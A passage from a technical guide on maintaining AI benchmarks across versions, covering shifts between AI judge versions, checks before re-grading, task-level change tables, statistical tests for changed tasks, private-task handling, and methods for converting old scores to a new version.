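| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions. A maintainer therefore can't correct for them by assuming that newer judges are stricter.

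The effect on rankings is harder to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for an output x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of x on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives to each criterion, b is its general leniency, and g converts the total into a score. If only b changes, all scores shift but the order stays the same, and a maintainer can correct for it. If w changes, some outputs change rank, and no formula based on the old scores can recover the new order. If g becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost everything the same score and is useless as a grader.

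They tested three pairs of open-weight judges on proposals for machine-learning research. The last column below shows how much more the membership of the top 30% changed between the two judges in a pair than when the same judge scored everything twice.

| Change of judge | Average shift, in standard deviations | Change in the top 30% | Beyond repeat scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
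| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Most of Qwen's turnover was ordinary noise, and the main change was in its leniency. Gemma's average change was small, but the order of the proposals changed because the new version was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, yet it wrote a different, relevant explanation for each one, so a maintainer who read only the explanations would have noticed nothing wrong. The same judge could tell good work from bad in code review, so a judge needs to be tested on the kind of work it will grade.

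In Meta's comparison on two coding benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 gave scores about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, but both judges ranked the agents in the same order. This is compatible with the results for Gemma, which concern individual proposals, because a benchmark ranks systems by their averages over many outputs, and some of the disagreements about individual outputs cancel out. Meta's agents also had clearly different scores under either judge. Closely matched systems could still swap places, and a fixed pass mark would need resetting even if the ranking stayed the same.

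### Overlap and a human-scored reference set

Before replacing a judge, maintainers should have both the old and new judges grade the same stored outputs. They should also run each judge twice, since two different judges will disagree at least as often as one judge disagrees with itself. When GPT-5.5 graded the same work twice on Meta's benchmarks, its agreement with itself was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If the old judge is no longer available, maintainers can still compare its stored verdicts with the new judge's, but they can't measure how often it disagrees with itself or use it to grade new systems.

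A small overlap can be enough to detect a shift. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays scored by both versions would usually be enough to detect four of the five changes in the table. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays.

Overlap grading shows how far two judges differ but not which is closer to the truth, so the maintainer also needs some outputs that people have scored. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average leniency. The judges' typical error fell only from 191 points to 160, because they still disagreed with people about which essays were better. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before the correction. Afterward, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The human scores came from an online practice service and contain errors too, so these figures probably overstate the judges' errors somewhat.

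The reference set should resemble the outputs that the judge will normally grade. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls on such a set. It checks first whether the new judge is worse at telling outputs apart, then whether it ranks them differently, and finally whether its scores are higher or lower overall. When they applied the test to a change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two judges disagreed on whether 12.5% of the reference proposals passed, compared with 33% in a larger collection. The small test correctly identified stricter scoring but badly underestimated the size of the effect.

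### Checks before publishing new scores

| Check | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Old grader on stored outputs | Published scores reappear, exactly for code and within normal variation for an AI judge |
| Coverage | Every output has a verdict, or the maintainer reports the ungraded ones separately |
| Known cases | Correct solutions pass; empty and irrelevant ones fail |
| Replay | Tool responses match the originals, apart from a small share fixed in advance |
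| Changed verdicts | The intended changes explain the gains and the losses for each system |
| Leaderboard | One grader version produced all the scores that readers will compare |

The known cases are easy to prepare. Shahidi and colleagues gave their grader the engineers' own code for 142 tasks, and the grader passed it every time. It never passed a change that only added a comment, code from a different task, or meaningless padding of the right length. It passed changes containing only the first half of the correct files between 8% and 28% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how often it accepts incomplete work.

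Coverage needs particular care with AI judges because software has to extract a verdict from their text. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges debated which of two answers was better. If the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points during the debates. The team hadn't stored the raw replies, so it couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the debate and how much from replacing those default votes.

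For replayed conversations, Liu recommends that the re-grading command stop with an error when too many tool responses differ from the originals. That would have prevented the false telecom scores. He also recommends publishing the old and new scores side by side, along with the grader's version, as τ²-bench's developers did for banking. If a re-grade fails one of these checks and the maintainer can't find the cause, the old scores should stay up with a notice about the known fault.

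## Comparing and publishing results task by task

Gains and losses can cancel out when a bridge system runs on a new version, just as they can in a re-grade. If a system gains 80 tasks and loses 75 on a benchmark of 500, its score rises by only one percentage point, although almost a third of its results have changed. Another system might gain the same 80 tasks without losing the 75. Its score would rise by 16 points, so the first system's one-point shift would be a poor estimate of the second's.

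### The table to publish

Maintainers can make these changes visible by publishing a table with one row per task. This invented extract shows successes out of attempts for two bridge systems, Cedar and Elm.

| Task | Status | Reason for the change | Cedar, old | Cedar, new | Elm, old | Elm, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-014 | Unchanged | – | 3/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| T-022 | Corrected | Answer key used the wrong unit | 0/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
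| T-031 | Removed | Website closed | 4/5 | – | 5/5 | – |
| T-058 | Unchanged | – | 5/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| T-107 | Added | More hard tasks needed | – | 1/5 | – | 4/5 |

The table should include the unchanged tasks because some may still behave differently, as T-058 does for Cedar. Counts are better than percentages, since 1/1 and 10/10 are both 100% but the second is much stronger evidence. A dash means nobody ran the task, which is different from failing all five runs (0/5). Each task should keep its identifier across versions, and a new task should never reuse a removed task's identifier.

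The reason for a change should be specific enough for a reader to guess which systems the change would help. Styles and Miller give several examples from WorkBench. One prompt always displayed "more than", even when the answer key was computed for "less than". The key for tasks about the "last N days" started a day too early. In another task, the code that found the person with the fewest overdue tasks left out anyone who had none. A careful system would have lost marks on all three, and a careless one might have passed by luck.

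### Splitting a change in score into parts

Suppose the old version of a benchmark has 100 tasks. The maintainers keep 80 unchanged, correct 10, remove 10 and add 20, so the new version has 110. Cedar solves 48 of the unchanged tasks on both versions. It solves 2 of the corrected tasks before the correction and 7 after. It solved 8 of the 10 removed tasks and solves 4 of the 20 added ones. Its score therefore falls from 58% to 53.6%. Making the corrections, removals and additions one at a time splits the fall into three parts.

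| Step | Solved | Tasks | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 58 | 100 | 58.0% | |
| Correct 10 tasks | 63 | 100 | 63.0% | +5.0 |
| Remove 10 tasks | 55 | 90 | 61.1% | −1.9 |
| Add 20 tasks | 59 | 110 | 53.6% | −7.5 |

Removing tasks lowered Cedar's score because it had done better on those tasks than on the rest. The added tasks lowered the score further because they are hard. Cedar scored 60% on the 80 common tasks both times, so it is no worse than before.

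The size of each part depends on the order of the steps, because each step changes the number of tasks that the next one divides by. If the maintainers add the new tasks first, then remove the old ones and make the corrections last, the parts are −6.3 for additions, −2.6 for removals and +4.5 for corrections, which still total −4.4. Averaged over all six possible orders, the parts are −6.9 for additions, −2.3 for removals and +4.8 for corrections.

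The order matters little here, as long as the maintainers state it. Putting corrections first has the advantage that +5.0 means five more solved tasks out of the same hundred.

The parts also differ between systems. Suppose Elm solves 76 of the unchanged tasks, 9 of the removed ones, 16 of the added ones, and 3 of the corrected ones before the correction and 10 after it. The same revision that lowered Cedar's score by 4.4 points raises Elm's from 88% to 92.7%, so the gap between the two systems grows from 30 points to 39.

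In practice, Cedar would rarely solve exactly 48 of the unchanged tasks in both runs. If it solved 51 the second time, the table would need a fourth line for the difference on unchanged tasks. That line would include run-to-run noise and any effect of a new harness or time limit, so a large number there means that something besides the task list has changed.

### WorkBench's eight points

Corrections to WorkBench raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57%. Styles and Miller report that the wording or correct answer changed in 56 of the 690 tasks (8%). The count rises to 90 to 95 tasks (about 14%) when it includes fixes to customer records and the grader that determine whether a correct attempt can pass. Styles and Miller conclude that 2024 and 2026 scores aren't directly comparable, and they trust only comparisons between models run on the 2026 version.

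The 43% in the original paper is the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of the corrections because it came from the 2024 harness. Using it would make the corrections appear to add 14 points instead of eight.

A task-level table would help to explain the eight-point gain, which is a net gain of about 55 tasks. If it came only from the 56 tasks in the narrow count, GPT-4 must have failed nearly all of them before the revision and passed nearly all of them afterwards, which seems unlikely for a model that still fails 43% of the benchmark. Some of the gain probably came from the wider group or from chance. The revision also made the tool descriptions clearer, and an agent sees these on every task, so tasks that Styles and Miller count as unaffected may have become easier too.

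The counts are hard to reconcile. The paper also reports that 56 charting tasks gained a second acceptable end date. If these were a separate group, at least 112 tasks would have changed, which exceeds the wider count. The two groups must therefore overlap, but readers would need a list of task identifiers to tell by how much.

### Why one run on each version misleads

A task's result can change between two runs even if nothing about the task has changed. If a system solves a task with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability

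2p(1 − p).

If a system solves a task half the time, two identical runs have a 50% chance of giving different results on that task. On a benchmark with 100 such tasks, about 50 results would change between the runs, roughly 25 in each direction. The overall score would hardly move, but a maintainer reading the list of changed tasks would see about 50 changes that appear to be effects of the revision.

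Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured such changes with repeated attempts. The study kept the questions fixed and changed the model, the reverse of a crosswalk, but the problem of telling real changes from noise is the same. Cacioli gave 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, to an older and a newer model from each of two families, Llama and Qwen. Each model answered every question ten times. To decide which changes were real, Cacioli borrowed an index that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved:

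(new success rate − old success rate) / standard error of the difference.

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the overall score rose by only 2.8 points, but 306 questions improved and 254 got worse. Among these questions, the median change was nine more or nine fewer correct answers out of ten. Qwen 3 did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law, so someone who chose between the two models by overall score would have picked the weaker one for legal work.

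For the Llama models, Cacioli also compared the repeated attempts with a single run of each model at temperature zero. The single runs missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. They flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 (25%) of those had no reliable change.

These two percentages are rough because Cacioli used one standard error for all questions, even though results vary most on questions of medium difficulty. For either Llama model, a difference of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. On a question that a model answers correctly half the time, a difference that large arises by chance about half the time, so some of the "missed" changes were probably noise. The Qwen result is more trustworthy because its changes were so large. Both pairs were small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

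The newer model mostly did better on questions that the older model nearly always got wrong, and mostly did worse on those it nearly always got right. Part of this is unavoidable, because a success rate of zero can't fall. Maintainers face the same effect when they look for faulty tasks among those that every system failed. Systems would do better on some of these tasks in a second run even if nothing were corrected. After choosing which tasks to correct, maintainers should therefore rerun the old versions and compare the results on the new versions with that rerun.

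The number of attempts limits what anyone can conclude about a single task. Suppose a system fails every attempt on the old version and passes every attempt on the new one. According to Fisher's exact test, a result that extreme in either direction would occur by chance up to 10% of the time with three attempts on each version, and up to 0.8% of the time with five. Three attempts can be enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but not to establish that one task has changed for one system.

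### Testing the unchanged tasks as a group

The simplest check on tasks that should behave as before is to compare one bridge system's results on all of them. McNemar's test works here as it does for re-graded outputs. With g gains and l losses, a common version of the test, used in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in AI answers, calculates

(|g − l| − 1)² / (g + l).

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Twelve gains and two losses give 5.8, which is good evidence of a shift. Twenty gains and ten losses give only 2.7, although the net gain is also ten tasks. When only a few results have changed, the exact form of the test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to evaluate a Yiddish language model.

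This test assumes the tasks are independent, and they often aren't. WorkBench generates ten tasks from each template, so a single fault can change ten results. Counting them separately would make the shift look far more certain than it is. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the average change per template.

Even a large benchmark may be unable to detect a small shift. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied paired tests to the ten leading models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to detect reliably. When a test finds no overall shift, scores on individual tasks may still have moved in opposite directions.

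### Tasks that become harder for some systems

T-058 in the table above is nominally unchanged. Elm still solves it every time, but Cedar went from five successes to none. Weaker systems normally fail a task more often than stronger ones, but Cedar's failures are more suspicious if other systems with the same overall score pass. Testing specialists call it *differential item functioning* when a task is harder for one group of systems than their overall ability predicts.

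The Mantel–Haenszel method is a standard way to check whether a task favors one group of systems over another. The analyst sorts the systems into bands of similar overall ability, then compares how two groups, such as models from two developers, score on the task within each band. Here is an invented result for one task.

| Ability band | Group 1 passes | Group 1 fails | Group 2 passes | Group 2 fails |
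|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Higher | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

In each band, the analyst multiplies group 1's passes by group 2's failures and divides by the number of systems, then adds the results across bands: (4 × 9)/20 + (9 × 4)/20 = 3.6. The same calculation with group 1's failures and group 2's passes gives (6 × 1)/20 + (1 × 6)/20 = 0.6. The ratio of the two sums is 6, so the odds of passing are six times as high in group 1 as in group 2 for systems of similar ability. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. To study a revision, the analyst can compute the ratio for both versions and look for tasks where it changed.

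The result depends heavily on how the analyst measures overall ability. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied the method to HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. HarmBench contains direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic on 398 requests. When they matched models on overall score, 13 requests favoured one developer, but only one did when they matched models separately on each type of request.

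A likely explanation is that one score was covering several abilities. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on what it memorised in training, so its overall refusal score is a poor guide to whether it will. But Stewart and colleagues warn that matching systems on the narrower scores could also have hidden real differences between the developers. The models within each group are also related, which weakens the evidence. A maintainer might reasonably match systems on the overall score and, separately, on the narrower scores, then start with the tasks that stand out in both comparisons.

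Another approach directly compares a task's difficulty between two versions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, did this for translated benchmarks, which resemble revisions that reword every task. They used the results of about 100 models to estimate each task's difficulty separately in each language. To account for some languages being harder overall, they aligned the difficulty scales using *anchor* tasks, whose difficulty rank had varied least across languages. Any remaining difference in a task's difficulty between languages was specific to that task.

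On a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the tested tasks were significantly easier or harder in another language than in English, after adjusting for the language's overall difficulty. On a general knowledge benchmark, the figure was 32%. For tasks with significant differences, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. Rewording a few tasks in the same language should affect difficulty much less, but these figures are a reason not to assume that tasks with the same meaning are equally difficult.

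The choice of anchors also matters in a crosswalk. Unchanged tasks are the obvious candidates, but some of them may have shifted in difficulty. Analysts usually handle this by repeatedly flagging suspicious tasks, dropping them from the anchors and estimating again. This method can't detect a change that makes every anchor harder by the same amount, so the earlier check on the whole group is still necessary.

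All of this requires many systems. Stewart and colleagues left out developers with fewer than eight models, a practical cut-off with no proof that eight is enough. A maintainer with only eight bridge systems in total would do better to repeat the attempts on odd-looking tasks and read the logs. If Cedar's attempts at T-058 all end with the same error message, the cause may be obvious without statistics.

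### Testing hundreds of tasks at once

If a maintainer tests 500 unchanged tasks separately and flags every result with a p-value below 0.05, chance alone will produce up to about 25 flags. Several methods can correct for this.

*Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false flag. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/500, the next with 0.05/499 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Even a single system that switches from failing every attempt to passing every attempt needs nine attempts on each version to get below the first threshold, 0.0001.

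The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the expected share of flags that are false. It compares the kth smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.05 × k/500 and flags every task up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold, so the tenth smallest only has to be below 0.001. Dhar and colleagues used this method. It suits a maintainer who wants a list of tasks to inspect by hand and can tolerate a few false flags. Holm's method is better for a public claim that a particular task is faulty.

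Stewart and colleagues instead simulated 5,000 sets of results in which no request favoured either developer, and recorded the largest difference in each set. They then flagged only those differences in the real results that were larger than 95% of the simulated maximums.

A flag is a reason to investigate a task, but deleting every flagged task can change the order of closely ranked models. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on five benchmarks using only the half of the tasks that differed least between model families. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other swapped places. Random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty reversed only 11% to 25% of such pairs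 on those benchmarks. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the selected half reversed no more pairs than random halves did.

Removing flagged tasks is therefore another revision and needs its own rows in the table. If the logs show that a task's conditions changed, the maintainer should move it from "unchanged" to "corrected" and give the reason. If they show nothing unusual, the task should stay.

### Private tasks

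Some maintainers keep tasks secret so that they don't end up in training data. WorkBench has been public since 2024 and has no secret portion, so Styles and Miller say its trend over time is best read as an upper limit on real progress. But outsiders can't check secret tasks. In *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue against proposals to encrypt benchmark data or put it behind closed interfaces, which they think would widen the gap between companies that own such data and everyone else.

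Their best evidence is a fault they found in a public test of simple deduction. They sorted about 1,000 questions into three groups by which models solved them, and the groups closely matched the correct answers. The answer was mostly "wolf" in one group, "sheep" in another, and "mouse" or "cat" in the third. The models' answers seemed to depend partly on how frightening each animal is, which nobody could have discovered from the overall scores.

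A maintainer can publish the decomposition of Cedar's score without revealing anything about individual tasks, because it uses only the totals for each status, such as 48 of 80 unchanged tasks. Adding the number of gains and losses among the unchanged tasks shows how much cancelled out. For a fuller table, the maintainer can replace task names with random identifiers and give general reasons, such as "answer corrected" rather than "answer changed from 12 to 14", which reveals the answer.

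Task-level results can also leak answers. When maintainers run a private benchmark through a company's interface, the company receives the prompts and its model's replies. If the company can match these to the published rows, it learns which replies were right. Shuffling the rows makes this harder, though a company could still match a distinctive pattern of successes. Publishing task-level results for every new entry is riskier, because a developer could submit different answers and see which results change. It is safer to publish them only for the bridge systems, and to show the full tasks to an independent auditor.

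A hash can prove that a private task has stayed the same, but an ordinary hash of the question and answer can reveal the answer. Anyone who knows or guesses a multiple-choice question can hash it with each possible answer and see which one matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this. If the maintainer uses the same key for both versions of the benchmark, readers can still compare hashes to see which tasks are identical, and an auditor who has the key can confirm it.

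Removed tasks are easier to handle, since the maintainer can publish them in full. But publishing them will spoil the old version for anyone who still wants to run new systems on it, so the maintainer should wait until the crosswalk is finished.

### Shared formats

A common file format lets people combine tables from different projects. *Every Eval Ever* proposes a format with an optional file that has one record per task. Each record contains the prompt, the reference answer, the system's output and the score. There is no separate field for a task's status, but maintainers can put the status and the reason for it in the general metadata field. The prompt is required, which makes the file awkward for private benchmarks. Their maintainers can share the overall results in this format and publish a reduced table separately.

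Each record can also carry a hash of the prompt and reference answer, which helps when identifiers are unreliable. The project's team used these hashes when they repeated some evaluations from HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks. For one benchmark, the official and new results had no tasks in common, even though both came from the same recipe. A change in row order during data processing had led the software to select different examples. Without the hashes, someone could easily have compared the two scores as if they came from the same test.

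Matching hashes don't guarantee that a task is unchanged. The hash covers only the text of the prompt and answer, so it stays the same if the maintainers alter the grader, the tools or the files an agent works on. For agent benchmarks, the maintainers should hash those files too.

Converting old results into a shared format can introduce errors. When the project's converter for lm-eval-harness, a popular harness, finds no numeric result for a task, it records a score of zero and marks the answer as incorrect. Anyone who counts successes and attempts from the converted file will therefore count missing results as failures. Comparing the totals with the original logs can reveal these errors before the totals are used in a crosswalk.

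Jiang and colleagues have built a similar collection, OpenEval, with more than 8 million responses to about 225,000 questions from 64 datasets. It groups responses by question, which makes it easier to find tasks with odd results across many systems. *Every Eval Ever* groups results by run, which preserves more detail about how each score was produced. A maintainer who stores the task identifier, benchmark version, system and attempt number with every result can group them either way later.

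## Converting scores from the old version to the new one

A task-level table shows how a revision affected a few bridge systems, but someone with a leaderboard full of old scores usually wants a rule for converting them. For example, they may want to estimate what a retired system that scored 80 on the old version would have scored on the new one. Educational testing has several formulas for this that are easy to apply in a spreadsheet. Interpreting the converted score is harder because its meaning depends on how similar the two versions are.

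### When two scores are interchangeable

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, treat equating as a link with strict requirements. The usual list has five:

- Both versions measure the same thing, which testing specialists call the *construct*.
- Both are equally reliable, so repeated testing would scatter the scores by the same amount.
- The conversion is *symmetric*: converting a score to the other version and back returns the original.
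- At every level of ability, it makes no difference to a test taker which version they get. This is *equity*.
- Every subgroup of test takers gives the same conversion. This is *invariance*.

Moses adds that people must take both versions under the same conditions, with the same instructions, timing, aids and scoring. For an AI benchmark, those conditions are the harness, the limits and the grader, so a revision that replaces the harness doesn't meet this requirement.

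Equity requires more than equal expected scores. Suppose a system solves any given task with probability 55%, and its developer wants to advertise a score of at least 60%. The system will reach that score by luck more than a quarter of the time on a version with 50 tasks, but less than 2% of the time on a version with 500. The developer would therefore much rather use the short version, even though the expected score is 55% on both.

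Invariance fails when two kinds of system with the same old score typically get different new ones. It doesn't require every system's score to change by the same amount. If a revision repairs tasks that were impossible, strong systems gain more than weak ones, and one formula can still describe the change.

METR's January 2026 revision of its time horizons failed to meet at least two of these requirements. Version 1.1 added long tasks that made it more precise for strong systems, so the two versions aren't equally reliable. It also used a new harness, which changed the testing conditions.

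Taken literally, the requirements rule out every revision. Moses calls them aspirational and notes that critics have found them vague or impossible. It is more useful to ask whether the remaining error is big enough to matter. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) uses a common threshold of half a reported score point, roughly the difference that rounding hides. On a leaderboard that reports whole percentages, the threshold is 0.5 points, which is hard to meet. In the earlier example on choosing systems, even 30 bridge systems left the average shift uncertain by 1.5 points, so most maintainers will have to settle for a concordance.

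### What a concordance permits

The redesigned SAT of 2016 covered different knowledge and skills from the old one. The College Board's *K–12 Educator Brief* therefore offers tables of estimated correspondences between old and new scores, and warns that a perfect comparison isn't possible.

| New SAT | Matching old SAT score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 700 | 600 | −100 |
| 1000 | 920 | −80 |
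| 1200 | 1130 | −70 |
| 1400 | 1340 | −60 |
| 1600 | 1600 | 0 |

No constant shift could have produced this table, since the gap reaches 100 points around 700 and disappears at both ends.

Two scores are matched when they have the same rank within some group of students. *Correspondences Between ACT and SAT I Scores* (Dorans, 1999) gives the example of a total of 125 on the ACT's four sections and 1400 on the SAT.

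A school can use such pairs to translate a cut-off, or to convert a new score before putting it into a formula built on old scores. But the College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison* warns against using such tables to convert averages, and the rows above show why. Two students with 400 and 1600 on the new SAT have an average of 1000, which converts to 920. If the school converts each score first, the average is still 1000. Anyone averaging benchmark scores should likewise convert each system's score first.

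A concordance could help a regulator whose rule applies to AI systems that score above 60% on a retired benchmark. It gives a threshold on the new version that about the same share of the systems used to build the concordance would exceed. It wouldn't justify telling a particular developer that its old system would have scored 41 on the new version.

How closely must two tests agree before a concordance is worth publishing? Dorans suggests looking at how much one score reduces the uncertainty about the other:

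reduction = 1 − √(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 0.866 cuts the uncertainty in half, and he doubts that a weaker predictor can stand in for the other score. The ACT and SAT totals in his data had a correlation of 0.92, which cuts it by about 60%. The cut-off is arbitrary, as he says himself. He also points out that among students who all score above 750 in mathematics, even two editions of the same SAT section would correlate too weakly to pass. A maintainer who tests only the leading AI systems should expect the same thing.

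Concordances also need a lot of data and go out of date. The current ACT–SAT tables, which ACT (2018) published with the College Board, used the scores of nearly 600,000 students, whereas a benchmark maintainer will be working with perhaps ten systems. The ACT now has fewer questions and gives more time for each, and ACT expects a new concordance study in 2027.

### Six bridge systems and four formulas

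Here is an invented crosswalk from an old benchmark to a harder replacement.

| System | Old version | New version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 30 | 18 | −12 |
| Hazel | 42 | 17 | −25 |
| Larch | 51 | 34 | −17 |
| Maple | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Oak | 71 | 54 | −17 |
| Pine | 82 | 56 | −26 |
| Mean | 56 | 35 | −21 |
| Standard deviation | 19.0 | 16.9 | 6.6 |

An old score is x, and its converted value is y. For each version, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the bridge systems' scores.

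A *constant shift*, which testing specialists call mean equating, adds the average change to every score:

y = x + (μ_new − μ_old).

It assumes that the revision moved strong and weak systems by the same number of points. Here it subtracts 21.

*Linear linking* also adjusts the spread:

y = μ_new + (σ_new / σ_old)(x − μ_old).

A system one standard deviation above average on the old version ends up one standard deviation above average on the new one. This assumes that the two score distributions have the same shape once their mean and spread match. The slope here is 16.9/19.0, or 0.89.

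*Equipercentile linking* drops the assumption about shape and matches ranks:

y = G⁻¹(F(x)).

F(x) is the share of systems that score x or lower on the old version, and G⁻¹ gives the new score with the same share at or below it. The SAT tables come from methods of this kind. With only six systems, the calculation amounts to sorting both columns, pairing the scores by rank and drawing straight lines between the pairs.

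*Regression* looks similar to linear linking but multiplies the slope by the correlation:

y = μ_new + r(σ_new / σ_old)(x − μ_old).

Linear regression gives the best straight-line estimate of a system's new score, assuming the system resembles those in the crosswalk. The correlation here is 0.94, so the slope is 0.83.

Now take a retired system that scored 80 on the old version.

| Method | Converted score | Converted back |
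|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | 59 | 80 |
| Linear linking | 56 | 80 |
| Equipercentile linking | 56 | 80 |
| Regression | 55 | 77 |

The last row shows why regression is not a form of equating. Predicting old scores from new ones takes a separate regression, which converts the strong system's 55 back to 77 instead of the original 80. Each round trip multiplies a score's distance from the average by r², which is 0.88 here.

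Regression is still the better choice for estimating a single retired system's score on the new version, because part of an unusually high old score was probably luck or a good match with those particular tasks. A symmetric method is better for converting a whole leaderboard because it preserves the spread between systems. The choice hardly matters when the correlation between old and new scores is close to 1.

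The uncertainty matters much more than the choice of formula in this example. The 95% prediction interval for one system is

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − μ_old)² / Σ(xᵢ − μ_old)²).

Here ŷ is the regression's prediction, s is the typical distance of the bridge systems from the line (6.5 points), n is 6, and t is 2.78. The three terms under the root are the scatter of individual systems (1), the uncertainty in the average (0.17), and the uncertainty in the slope (0.32), which grows with distance from the middle of the data. The result is 55 ± 22, or 33 to 77. A new system that scores 70 on the new version falls within that range, so we can't be confident that it is better than the retired one.

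With 20 bridge systems that had the same scatter and spread, the interval would shrink to about ±15, but even an unlimited number would only bring it down to ±13, because individual systems don't lie exactly on the line. The correlation of 0.94 easily passes Dorans's test despite the wide interval, which is a good reason not to treat that test as a measure of precision. With six systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.54 and 0.99.

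### Which methods survive a small sample

Equipercentile linking doesn't work with only six systems. In the invented data, a rise from 60 to 71 on the old version corresponds to a rise of 20 points on the new one, while a rise from 71 to 82 corresponds to only 2. These jumps are not credible, because they reflect which six systems were chosen. Using 20 systems would produce smaller jumps of the same kind. Testing programmes avoid this by using large samples and by *smoothing* the scores, which means fitting a gentle curve to them before linking.

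Linear linking is also unreliable. The 95% interval for the regression slope runs from 0.41 to 1.26, so differences between systems could either shrink or grow on the new version. A constant shift doesn't require estimating a slope, and its error on the six systems is about the same as the regression's (6.6 points against 6.5, after allowing for the extra number that the regression estimates). With 20 similar systems, the interval for the slope would be roughly 0.67 to 1.00, narrow enough to be of some use.

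Examiners have studied the problem of converting scores from small samples because some professional exams have only a few dozen candidates. In a 2011 paper summarised in the National Council on Measurement in Education's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), Kim, von Davier and Haberman compared several methods on real licensing tests with samples of 19 to 70 people. The test forms differed markedly in difficulty, so leaving the scores unconverted caused substantial bias. A compromise between a normal conversion and no conversion also did worse than the other linear methods. But in a simulation in the Turkish study *Küçük örneklemlerde kullanılan bazı test eşitleme yöntemlerinin DOOT deseni altında karşılaştırılması*, leaving the scores unconverted was the best choice overall.

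These results needn't conflict. Vařejková and colleagues combine the two sources of error in the usual way:

total error² = bias² + standard error².

Leaving the old scores unconverted adds no standard error, but it biases them by the full difference in difficulty between the versions. Shifting every old score by a constant removes that bias on average and adds a standard error of s/√n, where s is now the standard deviation of the shifts. Converting is therefore worthwhile only when the true difference is larger than s/√n, which in the invented crosswalk is 6.6/√6, or 2.7 points. The measured shift of 21 points is far above that. If a correction had moved the average by only one or two points, a maintainer might do better to publish the old scores unchanged with a note.

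*Small-Sample Equating by the Circle-Arc Method* (Livingston and Kim, 2008) proposes a conversion curve that needs only one estimated point. The examiner fixes the two ends in advance, estimates the middle point from the data and draws an arc through all three. In early tests, this method beat the constant shift. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* later found that the circle-arc method did surprisingly well even with larger samples, and that some other method consistently beat both no conversion and unsmoothed equipercentile linking.

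The arc has the same general shape as the SAT table, with fixed ends and a gap in between. It suits two forms of one exam, where a perfect candidate should get full marks on either. It can fail badly on a harder replacement, because a system can solve every task on a saturated benchmark and still fail many of the tasks that replace it. For the invented data, an arc that maps 0 to 0, 100 to 100 and the old average to the new average converts an old 80 to 63. It converts Pine's old score to 65, but Pine actually scored 56.

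Results from human exams don't transfer perfectly to AI benchmarks. Benchmark maintainers have an advantage in that each bridge system takes both versions, and Moses notes that this design needs fewer test takers than one in which different groups take different forms. But Livingston and Kim warn in a later chapter that the greater problem with a small sample is that it may not represent any population. This problem is worse for benchmarks, because twenty candidates for a licence have at least trained for the same profession, while it's not obvious what population six AI systems from four developers represent.

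With so little data, the change record can help to choose the formula. Suppose the only change was to repair the 10% of tasks that had been impossible. If the repaired tasks are about as hard as the others, then

y = x / 0.9,

and the maintainer can use the bridge systems to check this formula instead of estimating a slope from them. For a revision without such a clear explanation, a constant shift is probably the most that five to ten systems can support, and only for scores near the middle of the range they cover. With 15 to 20 well-spread systems, linear linking becomes reasonable if the slope clearly differs from 1.

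### Near the floor and the ceiling

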